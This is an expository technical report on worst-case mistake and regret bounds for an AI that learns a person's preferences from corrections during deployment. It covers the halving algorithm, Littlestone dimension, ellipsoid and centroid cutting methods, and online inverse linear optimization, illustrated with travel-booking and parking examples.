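# Worst-case bounds on errors while an AI learns human preferences during deployment

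## The setting: a learner that acts and is corrected

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies systems that learn while they are already at work. Such a system gets a task, acts, learns something about how good the action was, and goes on to the next task. There is no separate training phase, so every error counts. If the system is learning what a person wants, that person has to put up with its errors. For some kinds of preferences, the number of errors has a fixed limit that holds for every possible order of tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) posed the problem with AI safety in mind in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People have standards that they cannot state as a formula, but they can recognise a bad action and show a better one.

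Take an assistant that books travel for one person. The traveller cares about price, time and comfort, in proportions that the assistant does not know. The *utility vector* is the hidden list of these proportions, d weights in all, one for each feature of an outcome. The number d is the *dimension*, here 3. To score a flight, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for cheapness, 0.3 for speed and 0.1 for comfort, and the traveller can choose among three flights:

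| Flight | Cheapness | Speed | Comfort | Utility | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The traveller would choose A. An *ε-mistake* is a round in which the learner's action is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, measured by the human's own utility. With ε = 0.1, booking C is an ε-mistake but booking B is not. The learner does not see the last two columns.

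One round of the loop has four steps.

1. A task arrives, here a set of flights.
2. The learner picks one of them.
3. The human reacts. In the basic version the reaction is a *demonstration*: the human shows what they would have done.
4. The learner updates its *candidate set*, the utility vectors that still fit all the feedback so far. The choice of A over C, for instance, rules out every vector in which 0.6 times the speed weight plus 0.7 times the comfort weight comes to more than 0.7 times the price weight.

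Versions of the loop differ in when the human gives a demonstration. In Amin and colleagues' version, the human gives one only after an ε-mistake, so somebody has to judge every action. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026), the learner sees the human's choice after every round, but never the size of the loss.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) turned the travel example into an experiment in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They simulated 624 users with strong, weak or no preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw the user's pick. An ideal learner, which starts with all 624 users equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each pick, chose the right flight from new sets of three 58% of the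 time after one round and 81% after five. These figures are averages, and using a worst-case bound instead needs some justification.

### Why study the worst case

Classical statistics assumes that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution, so that tomorrow's trips resemble yesterday's. Learning can then be quick. Suppose the only unknown is the traveller's ceiling, the most they would pay extra for a direct flight, and the assistant has already seen 99 decisions. It can err on the next decision only if the new surcharge falls between the highest the traveller has accepted and the lowest they have refused. The new surcharge would then be the closest of all 100 to the ceiling, either from below or from above. At most two surcharges fit that description, and because all 100 come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the newest. The risk of an error is therefore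 at most 2%, whatever the distribution, and in round t it is at most 2/t.

If an opponent picks the surcharges and always asks about the middle of the gap, the assistant can be wrong every time until no gap remains.

Deployment need not be that hostile, but it breaks the statistical assumption in two ways. First, tasks change. The traveller takes a new job and starts to fly long-haul, with surcharges the assistant has never seen. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, argued that training data will always miss some features of a domain, so nobody can realistically declare the learning finished. Second, tasks depend on what the system did earlier. If it books a cheap itinerary with a tight connection, it may later have to rebook the traveller from an airport where they never meant to be.

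An *adversarial task sequence* covers both cases, because it allows tasks in the worst possible order, chosen with knowledge of everything the learner has done. A bound that holds for every such sequence also holds under unforeseen drift, so it is useful even if no malicious opponent exists.

This protection has a gap, which *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out. The standard theory lets tasks depend on past actions but still compares the learner with the best behaviour on *the same tasks*. In the missed-connection case, it compares the learner's rebooking with the best rebooking from the wrong airport, without counting the harm of being there in the first place.

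Even a worst-case analysis must restrict the adversary, because an adversary that can also choose the right answers freely can contradict every prediction. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives the standard example, due to Thomas Cover. The learner considers two rules, "always yes" and "always no", and the adversary makes it wrong in all T rounds, although the better rule is wrong in at most half of them. The usual restriction is *realizability*, the assumption that the true preferences lie within the class of models the learner considers. The adversary can still put off choosing which model is true, but at the end at least one candidate must fit every answer. Shalev-Shwartz calls this "a rather strong assumption on the environment", and it is surely strong for human preferences, since it requires that the human never err or change their mind.

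### The halving algorithm

Given realizability, even a very simple method gives a bound. Littlestone (1988) analysed it as the *halving algorithm* in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*.

Suppose the assistant starts with 1,024 candidate models of the traveller, and each task is to predict whether the traveller would pay a particular surcharge. The assistant gives the answer that most candidates imply, learns the right answer, and deletes every candidate that got it wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, the assistant deletes at least half of the remaining candidates. So at most 512 candidates remain after one mistake, 256 after two, 128 after three, and a single one after ten. The true model is never deleted, so this last candidate answers every question as the traveller would, and the assistant cannot make an eleventh mistake. With N candidates, the assistant makes at most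 log₂ N mistakes.

This is a *mistake bound*, a cap on the number of mistakes over the whole run that holds for every permitted sequence of tasks. It does not depend on the *horizon* T, the number of rounds, so the cap is ten whether there are a hundred trips or a million.

The vote matters because a learner that follows a single surviving candidate may eliminate only that candidate when it errs. For some classes of candidates, such a learner makes 1,023 mistakes.

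The cap of log₂ N mistakes also holds when yes-or-no questions are replaced by menus of flights, provided the traveller shows their choice and each candidate picks one flight. If the assistant books the flight with the most votes and is wrong, the traveller's choice had no more votes than the booked flight. It therefore had at most half of all votes, and only the candidates that voted for it remain. For the 624 simulated users of Qiu and colleagues, this gives at most 9 mistakes. Their experiment lasted only five rounds, so a cap of 9 rules out no outcome, whereas the ideal learner was right 80% of the time by the end. A worst-case bound is a poor forecast of typical performance, which is better estimated by measurement.

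### The exact count

Log₂ N can also be far higher than the true worst-case number of mistakes, because it depends only on the size of the class. If the traveller refuses to fly with exactly one of 1,024 airlines, there are again 1,024 candidate models, but an assistant that predicts "accepts" until it sees the refusal makes one mistake in total.

The exact measure comes from a *mistake tree*, a plan by which an adversary can keep a learner wrong. Here is one for four candidates, travellers whose ceilings are $50, $150, $250 and $350:

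```
                 pays $200 extra?
               no /            \ yes
     pays $100 extra?        pays $300 extra?
      no /     \ yes          no /     \ yes
       $50     $150           $250     $350
```

The adversary starts at the top and answers the opposite of what the learner predicts, moving left after answering "no" and right after answering "yes". It does the same at the next question. After two rounds, any deterministic learner has made two mistakes, and one candidate still fits both answers, as the rules require.

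The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest complete tree of this kind. It is 2 for the four ceilings, 10 for 1,024 ceilings, and 1 for the 1,024 airlines. Halving's cap is therefore exact for the 1,024 ceilings.

Littlestone proved that some learner always achieves this number. Before it answers, his *standard optimal algorithm* finds the deepest mistake tree for the candidates that would survive a "yes" and for those that would survive a "no", and gives the answer whose group has the deeper tree. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one, because if both groups had trees of the full depth k, joining them under the current question would give a tree of depth k + 1, which contradicts the definition of k. The gain over majority voting can be small. In one of his examples, with nine candidates and eight possible questions, majority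 voting can make three mistakes and the optimal algorithm never makes more than two. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) proved the matching result for learners that randomise, showing that the best achievable expected number of mistakes equals a probabilistic variant of the dimension.

The ceilings also show how much harder learning can be when an adversary controls the tasks. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which governs learning from independent tasks, equals 1 however many ceilings there are. The Littlestone dimension grows with the number of ceilings, and a continuous range of them has no finite mistake bound. A deployed assistant can rarely choose the order of its tasks. If it could choose the order of a fixed list of surcharges, it would go from lowest to highest, predict "yes" until the first "no", and be wrong once. *How many mistakes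 does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) cites a similar result for boxes in any number of dimensions, where two mistakes suffice if the learner chooses the order.

### Regret, and what it does not cap

Counting mistakes treats a slightly late arrival and a ruined holiday alike, as long as both exceed ε. *Regret* adds up the losses instead. If u is the utility vector, x*ₜ the best action in round t and xₜ the learner's action, then

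R_T = Σ (u·x*ₜ − u·xₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Three sorts of guarantee go by similar names in this literature, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Guarantee | Total loss in an endless run | Number of ε-mistakes | Number of actions that fall short at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret R_T/T goes to zero | may grow without limit | may grow without limit | may grow without limit |
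| Total regret stays at or below B | at most B | at most B/ε | may grow without limit |
| At most M actions fall short at all | at most M times the largest single loss | at most M | at most M |

Vanishing average regret is the weakest standard. A learner whose total regret after T rounds is √T has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. Its average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total keeps growing. Plaut and colleagues object that this standard permits arbitrarily many mistakes, and arbitrarily severe ones, as long as they become less frequent.

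A *horizon-free bound* does not grow with the number of rounds T, so it limits the total loss even over an endless run. Gupta and colleagues proved one for the loop in which the learner sees the human's choice after every round. If the utility vector and all actions have length at most 1, the total loss stays below 13√d, where d is the number of features. With four features, the total loss is less than 26.

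A finite bound on total regret also limits the number of mistakes. Every ε-mistake adds more than ε to the total, and no round subtracts anything, because the learner cannot do better than the best action. So if total regret is at most B, the learner makes at most B/ε ε-mistakes. A total of 26 allows at most 260 mistakes at ε = 0.1, and at most 2,600 at ε = 0.01. This argument holds only if regret is measured against the *best* action. If it is measured against a fallible human's own choices, the learner may beat the human in some rounds, and those gains can offset the regret from mistakes in others.

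The count also rises without limit as ε shrinks, so a learner with finite regret can keep making errors forever. For example, an endless series of losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to only 1. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved a horizon-free regret bound and noted that it does not imply a finite number of suboptimal recommendations. To guarantee a finite number, Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, assumed a margin, meaning that some set of weights makes the human's choice beat every alternative by a fixed amount in every task. This assumption can fail when flights differ by only a few cents and a few minutes.

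A cap on the number of ε-mistakes does not by itself cap regret, since a learner may lose just under ε in every round forever. Regret also does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) criticizes it for this and proposes counting the errors at every level of ε at once.

None of these guarantees determines when the mistakes happen. Littlestone noted that an adversary can repeat one familiar task for as long as it likes before introducing tasks the learner cannot yet handle. Christiano added that the cap depends on continued feedback, so a system that learns for a month and is then deployed without further learning may repeat the same error indefinitely. Even an assistant that keeps learning can book one commuter route for a year without a mistake, and could still make all ten mistakes the bound allows once the traveller starts planning a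 first trip abroad.

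## Counting mistakes with a shrinking set of candidate preferences

The halving algorithm works for 1,024 possible travellers, but not for weights that can take any value between −1 and 1. Infinitely many utility vectors can then fit the feedback, and halving an infinite set still leaves infinitely many. A finite bound is still possible if the learner measures the *volume* of the candidate set instead of counting its members, and if only ε-mistakes count. The tolerance ε matters because two people with almost the same weights never disagree by much about any task, so the learner does not have to tell them apart.

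### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person act and infers which reward would explain the behaviour. Usually many rewards explain it equally well. A driver who stops at every crossing may care about pedestrians or about fines, and watching them at one kind of crossing won't show which. Amin and colleagues therefore let the agent and the same person face many tasks in a row, and asked how often the agent would surprise the person. Their motivation was that spelling out a goal in detail is tedious, while an abstract goal leaves room for behaviour that nobody wanted.

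In this model, the person's reward has two parts. The utility vector, θ, represents the person's standing concerns, which stay the same in every task and are hidden from the agent. The other part, R, is specific to the task, and the agent knows it. If the task is to park a car, R rewards a parked car, and θ covers what good drivers do anyway, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The person wants the agent to maximise θ + R. The agent also knows how the world responds to each action, so the theory covers only errors that come from not knowing θ and excludes others, such as misjudging the car's braking distance.

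Parking takes many steps, unlike the single choice of a flight in the earlier example, so Amin and colleagues use the *state occupancy vector* to describe behavior over time. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each state, and its occupancy vector lists the share of time it spends in each one. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so early steps count more than late ones. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its occupancy times the reward there, which is the same kind of sum that scored the flights.

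Suppose γ = 0.9 and the car has two policies. It can park immediately in a gap where it blocks a neighbour, or drive for two steps and park in a free space. The two driving steps have weights 0.1 and 0.09. R gives 1 for being parked anywhere, and θ subtracts 0.5 for blocking a neighbour.

| Policy | On the road | Parked, blocking | Parked, free space | Value under R alone | Value under θ + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
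| Squeeze in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drive on | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An agent that looks only at R squeezes in and loses 0.31.

The entries of an occupancy vector always add up to 1, so raising θ by the same amount in every state changes no decision. Amin and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the weight of one reference state at 0. If that state is the road, two unknown weights remain, and d = 2. In general, d is the number of states minus one. The number of policies can be far larger. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million. The mistake bound does not depend on that number, although the agent still has to find the best policy for whatever reward it assumes.

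Flights fit the same scheme, with features in place of states, but the features must be rescaled. The theorem assumes that the absolute values of the entries in each option's vector add up to at most 1. Flight A in the earlier table has 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4, which is above this limit. Dividing every feature by d = 3 fixes this, and Amin and colleagues rescale in the same way. The rescaling also divides every loss by 3, so a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.033.

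### The ellipsoid algorithm

Amin and colleagues adapted a classical method from linear programming. An ellipsoid (a stretched ball) contains every utility vector that is still possible, and the agent acts as if the ellipsoid's centre, c, were the true utility vector.

1. Start with the smallest ball around the cube of all vectors whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Its radius is √d.
2. When a task arrives, choose the policy that is best under c + R. Call its occupancy vector x.
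3. If the human is satisfied, change nothing.
4. After an ε-mistake, the human shows the best policy, with occupancy vector x*. Cut the ellipsoid through its centre and keep the vectors θ′ with (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) ≥ 0. These are the vectors that value the switch from x to x* at least as highly as the centre does.
5. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. The centre of this new ellipsoid is the next guess.

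In the parking example, the candidate weights initially fill a circle of radius 1.41 around (0, 0), where the first number is the weight on blocking and the second the weight on a free space. Both weights are zero at the centre, so the car follows R alone and squeezes in. The loss of 0.31 exceeds ε = 0.1, so this counts as a mistake, and the human shows the car how to drive on. The difference x* − x is (−1, 0.81), so the cut discards every vector whose blocking weight exceeds 0.81 times its free-space weight. The smallest ellipse around the remaining vectors has its centre at about (−0.37, 0.30) and 77% of the circle's area. Under this new guess, squeezing in is worth 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 and driving on is worth 0.81 × 1.30 = 1.05. The car now correctly drives on, although its weights are still some way from the true (−0.5, 0).

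The algorithm doesn't use all the available information. The human drove on even though R favoured squeezing in by a margin of 0.19, which would justify a deeper cut, and the new ellipse includes some vectors that the cut had just removed. But an ellipsoid is simpler to track, because a centre and a d × d matrix describe it completely, whereas the exact candidate set can gain a new face with every mistake.

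### Why the mistakes run out

The proof needs three facts.

The cuts never remove the true θ. An ε-mistake means that (θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The agent chose x because it was best under the centre c, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels R and leaves (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The cut discards only vectors that make this product negative when substituted for θ.

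A small neighbourhood of θ also remains. Any discarded vector θ′ satisfies (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, and subtracting this from the previous result gives (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x sum to at most 2, so the product can exceed ε only if θ′ differs from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Every vector within ε/2 of θ in all its weights therefore remains. If θ is in a corner of the starting cube, part of this neighbourhood lies outside the cube, but a ball of radius ε/4 always fits in the part inside.

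Meanwhile the volume falls. By a standard result on ellipsoids, each cut and re-enclosure multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume starts at that of a ball of radius √d and can never drop below that of a ball of radius ε/4. In d dimensions the ratio between the two is (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes, then

M / (2(d+1)) ≤ d·ln(4√d/ε), and so M ≤ 2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε).

Amin and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2. Like the cap for halving, it holds for every sequence of tasks and does not depend on the horizon.

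With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes for d = 10 and about 121,000 for d = 100. At one mistake a day, an AI would take more than 330 years to make 121,000 mistakes. For the traveller with three weights and the rescaled tolerance of 0.033, the bound is 128 bad bookings. Reducing the tolerance raises the bound much less than increasing d does. With d = 10, a tolerance ten times smaller raises it only from 1,065 to 1,571.

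The factor d², which makes the bound large, comes from step 5. Each cut removes half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid around the remaining half is almost as large as the old one. The proof guarantees only that each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4% for d = 10 and 0.5% for d = 100.

### Acting on the centroid instead

Suppose the agent skips the enclosing step, keeps exactly the part of the starting cube that remains after the cuts, and acts on the *centroid* of that body, its centre of gravity. The body is convex because each cut is flat. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least (d/(d+1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. This fraction is 1/2 for d = 1 and 4/9 for d = 2, and it never falls below 1/e, about 37%. Each mistake therefore removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume, however many weights there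 are.

The rest of the count is short. The starting cube has volume 2ᵈ. Around θ, or just beside it if θ is in a corner, a cube with sides of length ε/2 survives, and its volume is (ε/2)ᵈ. After M mistakes at most (1 − 1/e)ᴹ of the starting volume remains, so

M ≤ d·ln(4/ε) / 0.459 ≈ 2.18·d·ln(4/ε).

With ε = 0.1, this bound allows up to 80 mistakes for d = 10 and 804 for d = 100. The traveller's maximum falls from 128 bad bookings to 31. Amin and colleagues showed a lower bound of the same order, d·log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable.

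This report derives the formula with the constant 2.18 from Grünbaum's theorem and the surviving neighbourhood in Amin and colleagues' proof. The closest published argument is in *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026), where a system learns how a user ranks n restaurants. Each time the system proposes a complete ranking, the user points out one pair in the wrong order. The possible rankings correspond to cells of equal volume in an n-dimensional cube, and the system proposes the ranking whose cell contains the centroid of the remaining region. Each truthful complaint then removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume, so the system finds the ranking after on the order of n·log n complaints.

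A majority vote, as in the halving algorithm, can fail to produce a ranking. Three candidate rankings of restaurants a, b and c can yield majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a. The centroid avoids such cycles because it is a single point with a single ranking. Using a single point also makes the parking agent a *proper learner*, which means that it fixes an estimate of the utility vector before it sees the options and then picks the best option under that estimate. Its behaviour therefore always matches what some possible person would want.

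Other published bounds have the same order without using the centroid. *Margin-Independent Online Multiclass Learning via Convex Geometry* (2021) proved a mistake bound of order d·log(1/γ) + d·log d for yes-or-no classifiers, where γ is a margin by which every example clears the boundary. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) studied a setting closer to the preference problem, in which the learner sees the human's choice after every round but isn't told whether its own choice was a mistake. If losses cannot exceed 1, at most log₂ N + j rounds have a loss above 2⁻ʲ, where N is the number of sample vectors needed to approximate every possible preference to within half of 2⁻ʲ. For linear preferences, this means at most 69 rounds with a loss above 1/16 when d = 10, and at most 662 when d = 100. The learner chooses by a weighted vote over all the sample vectors,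 whose number grows exponentially with d.

#### What the centroid costs to compute

Achieving the smaller count takes more computation. Updating an ellipsoid takes on the order of d² arithmetic operations. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) notes that computing the exact centroid of a convex body is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. The agent can instead approximate the centroid by taking a random walk through the body and averaging the points it visits. Alon and colleagues expect this to work in polynomial time for their rankings, though they did not work out the guarantee.

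*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts through an approximate centroid. If the cut misses the true centroid by a fraction s of the body's width in that direction, it still removes at least 1/e − 2s(d+1) of the volume. For d = 10 and a miss of 1%, the guaranteed share falls from 37% to 15%, and the mistake bound rises from 80 to about 230. For d = 100, the miss must stay below 0.18% for the theorem to guarantee any reduction. The sampling therefore has to be more precise in higher dimensions, where the gain over the ellipsoid method is also larger.

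Since October 2026 there has been an intermediate option, Gupta and colleagues' learner, which is deterministic and runs in polynomial time. Its total-loss bound of 13√d is for utility vectors of length at most 1, but Amin and colleagues allow d weights between −1 and 1, so their vectors can be as long as √d. On their scale, the total loss is therefore at most 12.75·d, and the number of ε-mistakes is at most 12.75·d/ε. The bound on ε-mistakes still holds if the human gives a demonstration only after ε-mistakes, because the learner can skip all other rounds.

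| Bound on ε-mistakes | d = 10, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 100, ε = 0.1 | d = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 1,065 | 1,571 | 121,000 | 168,000 |
| Total loss divided by ε | 1,275 | 12,750 | 12,750 | 127,500 |
| Exact centroid | 80 | 131 | 804 | 1,306 |

With many weights and a coarse tolerance, the newer method's worst-case bound on mistakes is almost ten times smaller than the ellipsoid method's, and it requires a manageable amount of computation. But the ellipsoid method's bound is eight times smaller when there are few weights and the tolerance is fine.

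#### Why small errors should not trigger a cut

Both volume arguments require the learner to ignore some of the information available to it. Every cut stays some distance from θ because the agent cuts only after an ε-mistake. If it also cut after a loss far below ε, say 0.001, the cut would still keep θ but could pass very close to it and remove most of the neighbourhood that the proof relies on. The remaining volume would then have no lower bound, so the argument would not limit the number of mistakes. The same problem arises if the agent uses a demonstration to compare x* with all the policies it did not choose, since some of them may be almost as good as x*.

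In the problem studied in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016), the learner guesses a number in each round and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low, however small the error. The plain centroid rule can then suffer regret of order d²·log(1/(ε√d)), which brings back the factor d². Gollapudi and colleagues note more generally that classical cutting methods soon produce one cut close to the hidden vector but don't guarantee that later cuts will be close too.

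### When the human shows a single run

So far we have assumed that the human reveals a whole policy, or at least its occupancy vector. In practice, people show a single run, such as taking the wheel and parking the car once. Amin and colleagues extended the method to this case, with several changes.

The human now judges the agent's single actions rather than how well a run went, because the outcome of one run depends partly on luck. An action counts as an error if taking it and then behaving perfectly is worth at least ε less than behaving perfectly from the start.

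Where the human's run begins also matters, so Amin and colleagues have the human take over in the state where the agent went wrong. Suppose the car parks well except when a cyclist comes up beside it, which happens once in 50 attempts. If the human responded to the error by parking again from the beginning, there would probably be no cyclist, and the demonstration would contain nothing about the error. The comparison would also be skewed. The human steps in only after runs with an error, which are not typical, so a fresh run by the human may on average earn *less* reward than the agent's.

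This puzzled one of the reviewers of Amin and colleagues' paper. An error in a state that the agent rarely reaches hardly lowers the value of its policy, so the new criterion looked stricter than the old one, and it is. The proof treats each error as a separate task that starts in the problematic state, which is allowed because the adversary is free to choose where tasks start. An error involving the cyclist therefore counts in full, however rarely a cyclist appears, which makes this way of counting more useful for safety.

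A single run is a noisy sample of the human's policy, so a cut based on one run could remove the true θ. The agent therefore collects n errors, averages the human's runs and makes one cut with the average. It doesn't need to sample its own behavior, because it knows the environment and can compute its expected occupancy. Each of the human's runs can stop after a limited number of steps, 48 if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The random error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and must be below ε/3 for the cut to be safe, so n must grow like 1/ε². The number of cuts is still of order d², up to a logarithm. Multiplying the number of cuts by n gives the bound in Theorem 5, which is at most of order d²/ε² mistakes, apart from logarithmic factors.

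Making the tolerance ten times finer now multiplies the bound by about 100, whereas the bound for full demonstrations rose by half. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, since an unlucky batch can mislead the agent. Because the agent does not change its estimate until a batch is full, the human may show it a dozen times how to deal with the cyclist and it will still make the same error the thirteenth time. The theorem allows these repeated errors, but a passenger would be unlikely to accept them.

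### The human's share of the work

Amin and colleagues give two arguments for having the human judge the agent in every task. First, the human only has to signal whether the loss exceeds ε, not how large it is. Second, if a policy falls short but the human does not notice, the shortfall arguably should not count as a mistake.

The paper's reviewers for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, liked the theory but had doubts about its use. One wanted a concrete example to support the claim that the supervision is reasonable, and found the introduction's examples too close to "strong AI" to show how the algorithms would work in practice. Another thought it hard to judge whether the approach is tractable in interesting domains. A third asked for empirical results, which the published paper does not include.

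The first argument holds if the human can tell good policies from bad ones at a glance, as when a car boxes in a neighbour. The second is weaker because it keeps the theorem true by not counting errors the human cannot see, such as a car leaking its owner's location while parking well. Those errors may be the worst ones for an AI system that handles complicated work.

The proof handles a human who overlooks mistakes better than one who corrects trivial ones. The agent learns nothing from an overlooked mistake, but the bound still holds for the mistakes that the human reports. If the human also corrects losses far below ε, the agent cannot tell that they are trivial, because it never sees the size of a loss. Its cuts may then pass very close to θ, and the proof no longer bounds the number of mistakes.

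The theorem also limits only the number of demonstrations the human gives. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, an agent that acts on the exact centroid needs at most 80 demonstrations in 100,000 tasks, but the human still has to judge the agent 100,000 times. In Gupta and colleagues' loop, the human doesn't have to make these judgements but does have to make their own choice in all 100,000 tasks.

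## Bounding the total loss when only the human's choice is seen

Some systems can observe people's choices without asking them for extra work. A navigation app suggests a route, and the driver takes whichever route they like. The app records the driver's route, but not how much worse its own suggestion would have been. Gollapudi and colleagues studied this problem with route planning in mind and called it *contextual recommendation*. Most later papers call it *online inverse linear optimization*, because the human solves an optimization problem in every round and the learner infers the objective from the solutions.

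As before, xₜ is the learner's recommendation in round t, and x*ₜ is the human's choice, the best option under their utility vector u. By convention, u and all the options have length at most 1, so the loss from a single recommendation is at most 2.

The volume arguments behind the ellipsoid and centroid methods do not apply directly, because they require the learner to ignore errors smaller than ε, and a learner that sees only the human's choice cannot tell a small error from a large one. Researchers have therefore tried to bound the total loss instead. For general sets of options, it took from 2017 to 2026 to find a bound that neither grows with the number of rounds nor grows exponentially with the number of weights.

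### Learning from the difference between two options

Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, used ordinary gradient descent, an approach that three of them had first published in 2017. The learner keeps an estimate pₜ of the utility vector, starting from p₁ = 0, and recommends the option that is best under it. After seeing the human's choice, it takes the difference δₜ = x*ₜ − xₜ and moves the estimate a small step in that direction:

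pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ηδₜ.

Suppose routes have two features, speed and quiet. The driver's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the current estimate is (0.5, 0). A fast route scores (0.8, 0.1) and a quiet one (0.3, 0.7). The learner recommends the fast route because, under its estimate, that route is worth 0.40 and the quiet one 0.15. The driver takes the quiet route, which is worth 0.74 to them, while the fast one is worth 0.56. Subtracting the fast route's features from the quiet route's gives δ = (−0.5, 0.6). With η = 0.1, adding ηδ moves the estimate to (0.45, 0.06).

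The proof that this works is short. The human prefers x*ₜ, so u·δₜ ≥ 0. The learner preferred xₜ, so pₜ·δₜ ≤ 0. Subtracting pₜ·δₜ from u·δₜ can therefore only make it larger:

(u − pₜ)·δₜ ≥ u·δₜ.

The right-hand side is the loss in round t. Now compare the squared distance from the estimate to u before and after the step. Since δₜ has length at most 2,

|pₜ₊₁ − u|² = |pₜ − u|² − 2η(u − pₜ)·δₜ + η²|δₜ|² ≤ |pₜ − u|² − 2η·(loss in round t) + 4η².

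The squared distance is at most 1 at the start and can never be negative. Adding up all T rounds gives 2ηR_T ≤ 1 + 4η²T, and the step size η = 1/(2√T) turns this into R_T ≤ 2√T. (Bärmann and colleagues also pull the estimate back into the permitted range after each step, which this version of the argument does not need.)

The total loss is then at most 200 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over a million. The bound grows because every step may add 4η² to the distance. The steps stay equally long in all directions, including those in which the learner has already had plenty of feedback. Most later progress comes from treating these directions differently.

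### A game of guessing a hidden point

Gollapudi and colleagues used the same inequality to turn the recommendation problem into a simpler game. A point u lies hidden in a ball. In each round the learner guesses a point pₜ, and an opponent answers with a direction vₜ, a vector of length 1. The opponent may choose any direction as long as u lies on the side of pₜ to which vₜ points. Each answer thus places u in a half-space whose boundary passes through the guess. The learner's loss in the game is

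rₜ = (u − pₜ)·vₜ,

the distance from u to that boundary.

Any strategy for this game gives a recommendation method. The learner uses the guess pₜ as its estimate, recommends the best option under it, and treats the direction of δₜ as the opponent's answer, vₜ = δₜ/|δₜ|. The inequality above shows that this answer is always legal. It also relates the two kinds of loss:

u·δₜ ≤ (u − pₜ)·δₜ = |δₜ|·rₜ ≤ 2rₜ.

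So the regret of the recommendations is at most twice the total loss in the game. If the human takes the recommended option, δₜ is zero and the learner skips the round.

In the driver's case, the recommendation loses 0.18. The difference δ has length 0.78 and the loss in the game is 0.55, so the reduction bounds the driver's loss by 1.10. Part of the gap between 0.18 and 1.10 comes from replacing 0.78 by 2. The rest is the 0.25 by which the estimate favoured the wrong route, which counts in the game but does not add to the driver's loss. Bounds obtained through the reduction may therefore be well above the actual loss.

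The opponent in this game can choose the direction after seeing the guess. The reduction requires this because, with a different estimate, the learner would have recommended a different route and δₜ would have pointed elsewhere. In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues found a horizon-free bound that is polynomial in d for a weaker opponent, which must fix the line of its answer in advance and can only choose between the line's two directions. That result does not transfer to single recommendations.

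### Methods that cut away candidates

An obvious strategy is to keep all the utility vectors that fit the answers so far and guess somewhere in the middle. One choice of middle is the *circumcentre*, the direction whose largest angle to any remaining vector is as small as possible. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) shows that an adversary can choose tasks whose answers hardly move the circumcentre, so that the total loss grows in proportion to T. The paper instead encloses the remaining vectors in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and uses the circumcentre of that cone, which gives a bound of order d⁴ log T. This grows much more slowly than √T, but with ten weights and constants ignored, it falls below 2√T only after more than ten billion rounds.

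Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the d⁴ factor to d by going back to guessing the centroid. To handle cuts that pass very close to u, they thicken the candidate set by 1/T and guess the centroid of the thickened set, whose volume never falls below that of a ball of radius 1/T.

If the candidate set is wider than about 43·d/T in the direction of the cut, the thickened volume falls by at least 10%, which can happen only on the order of d log T times. In every other round, the candidate set is so narrow that the loss is at most of order d/T, so even T such rounds add a loss of at most order d. The total loss is therefore at most of order d log T.

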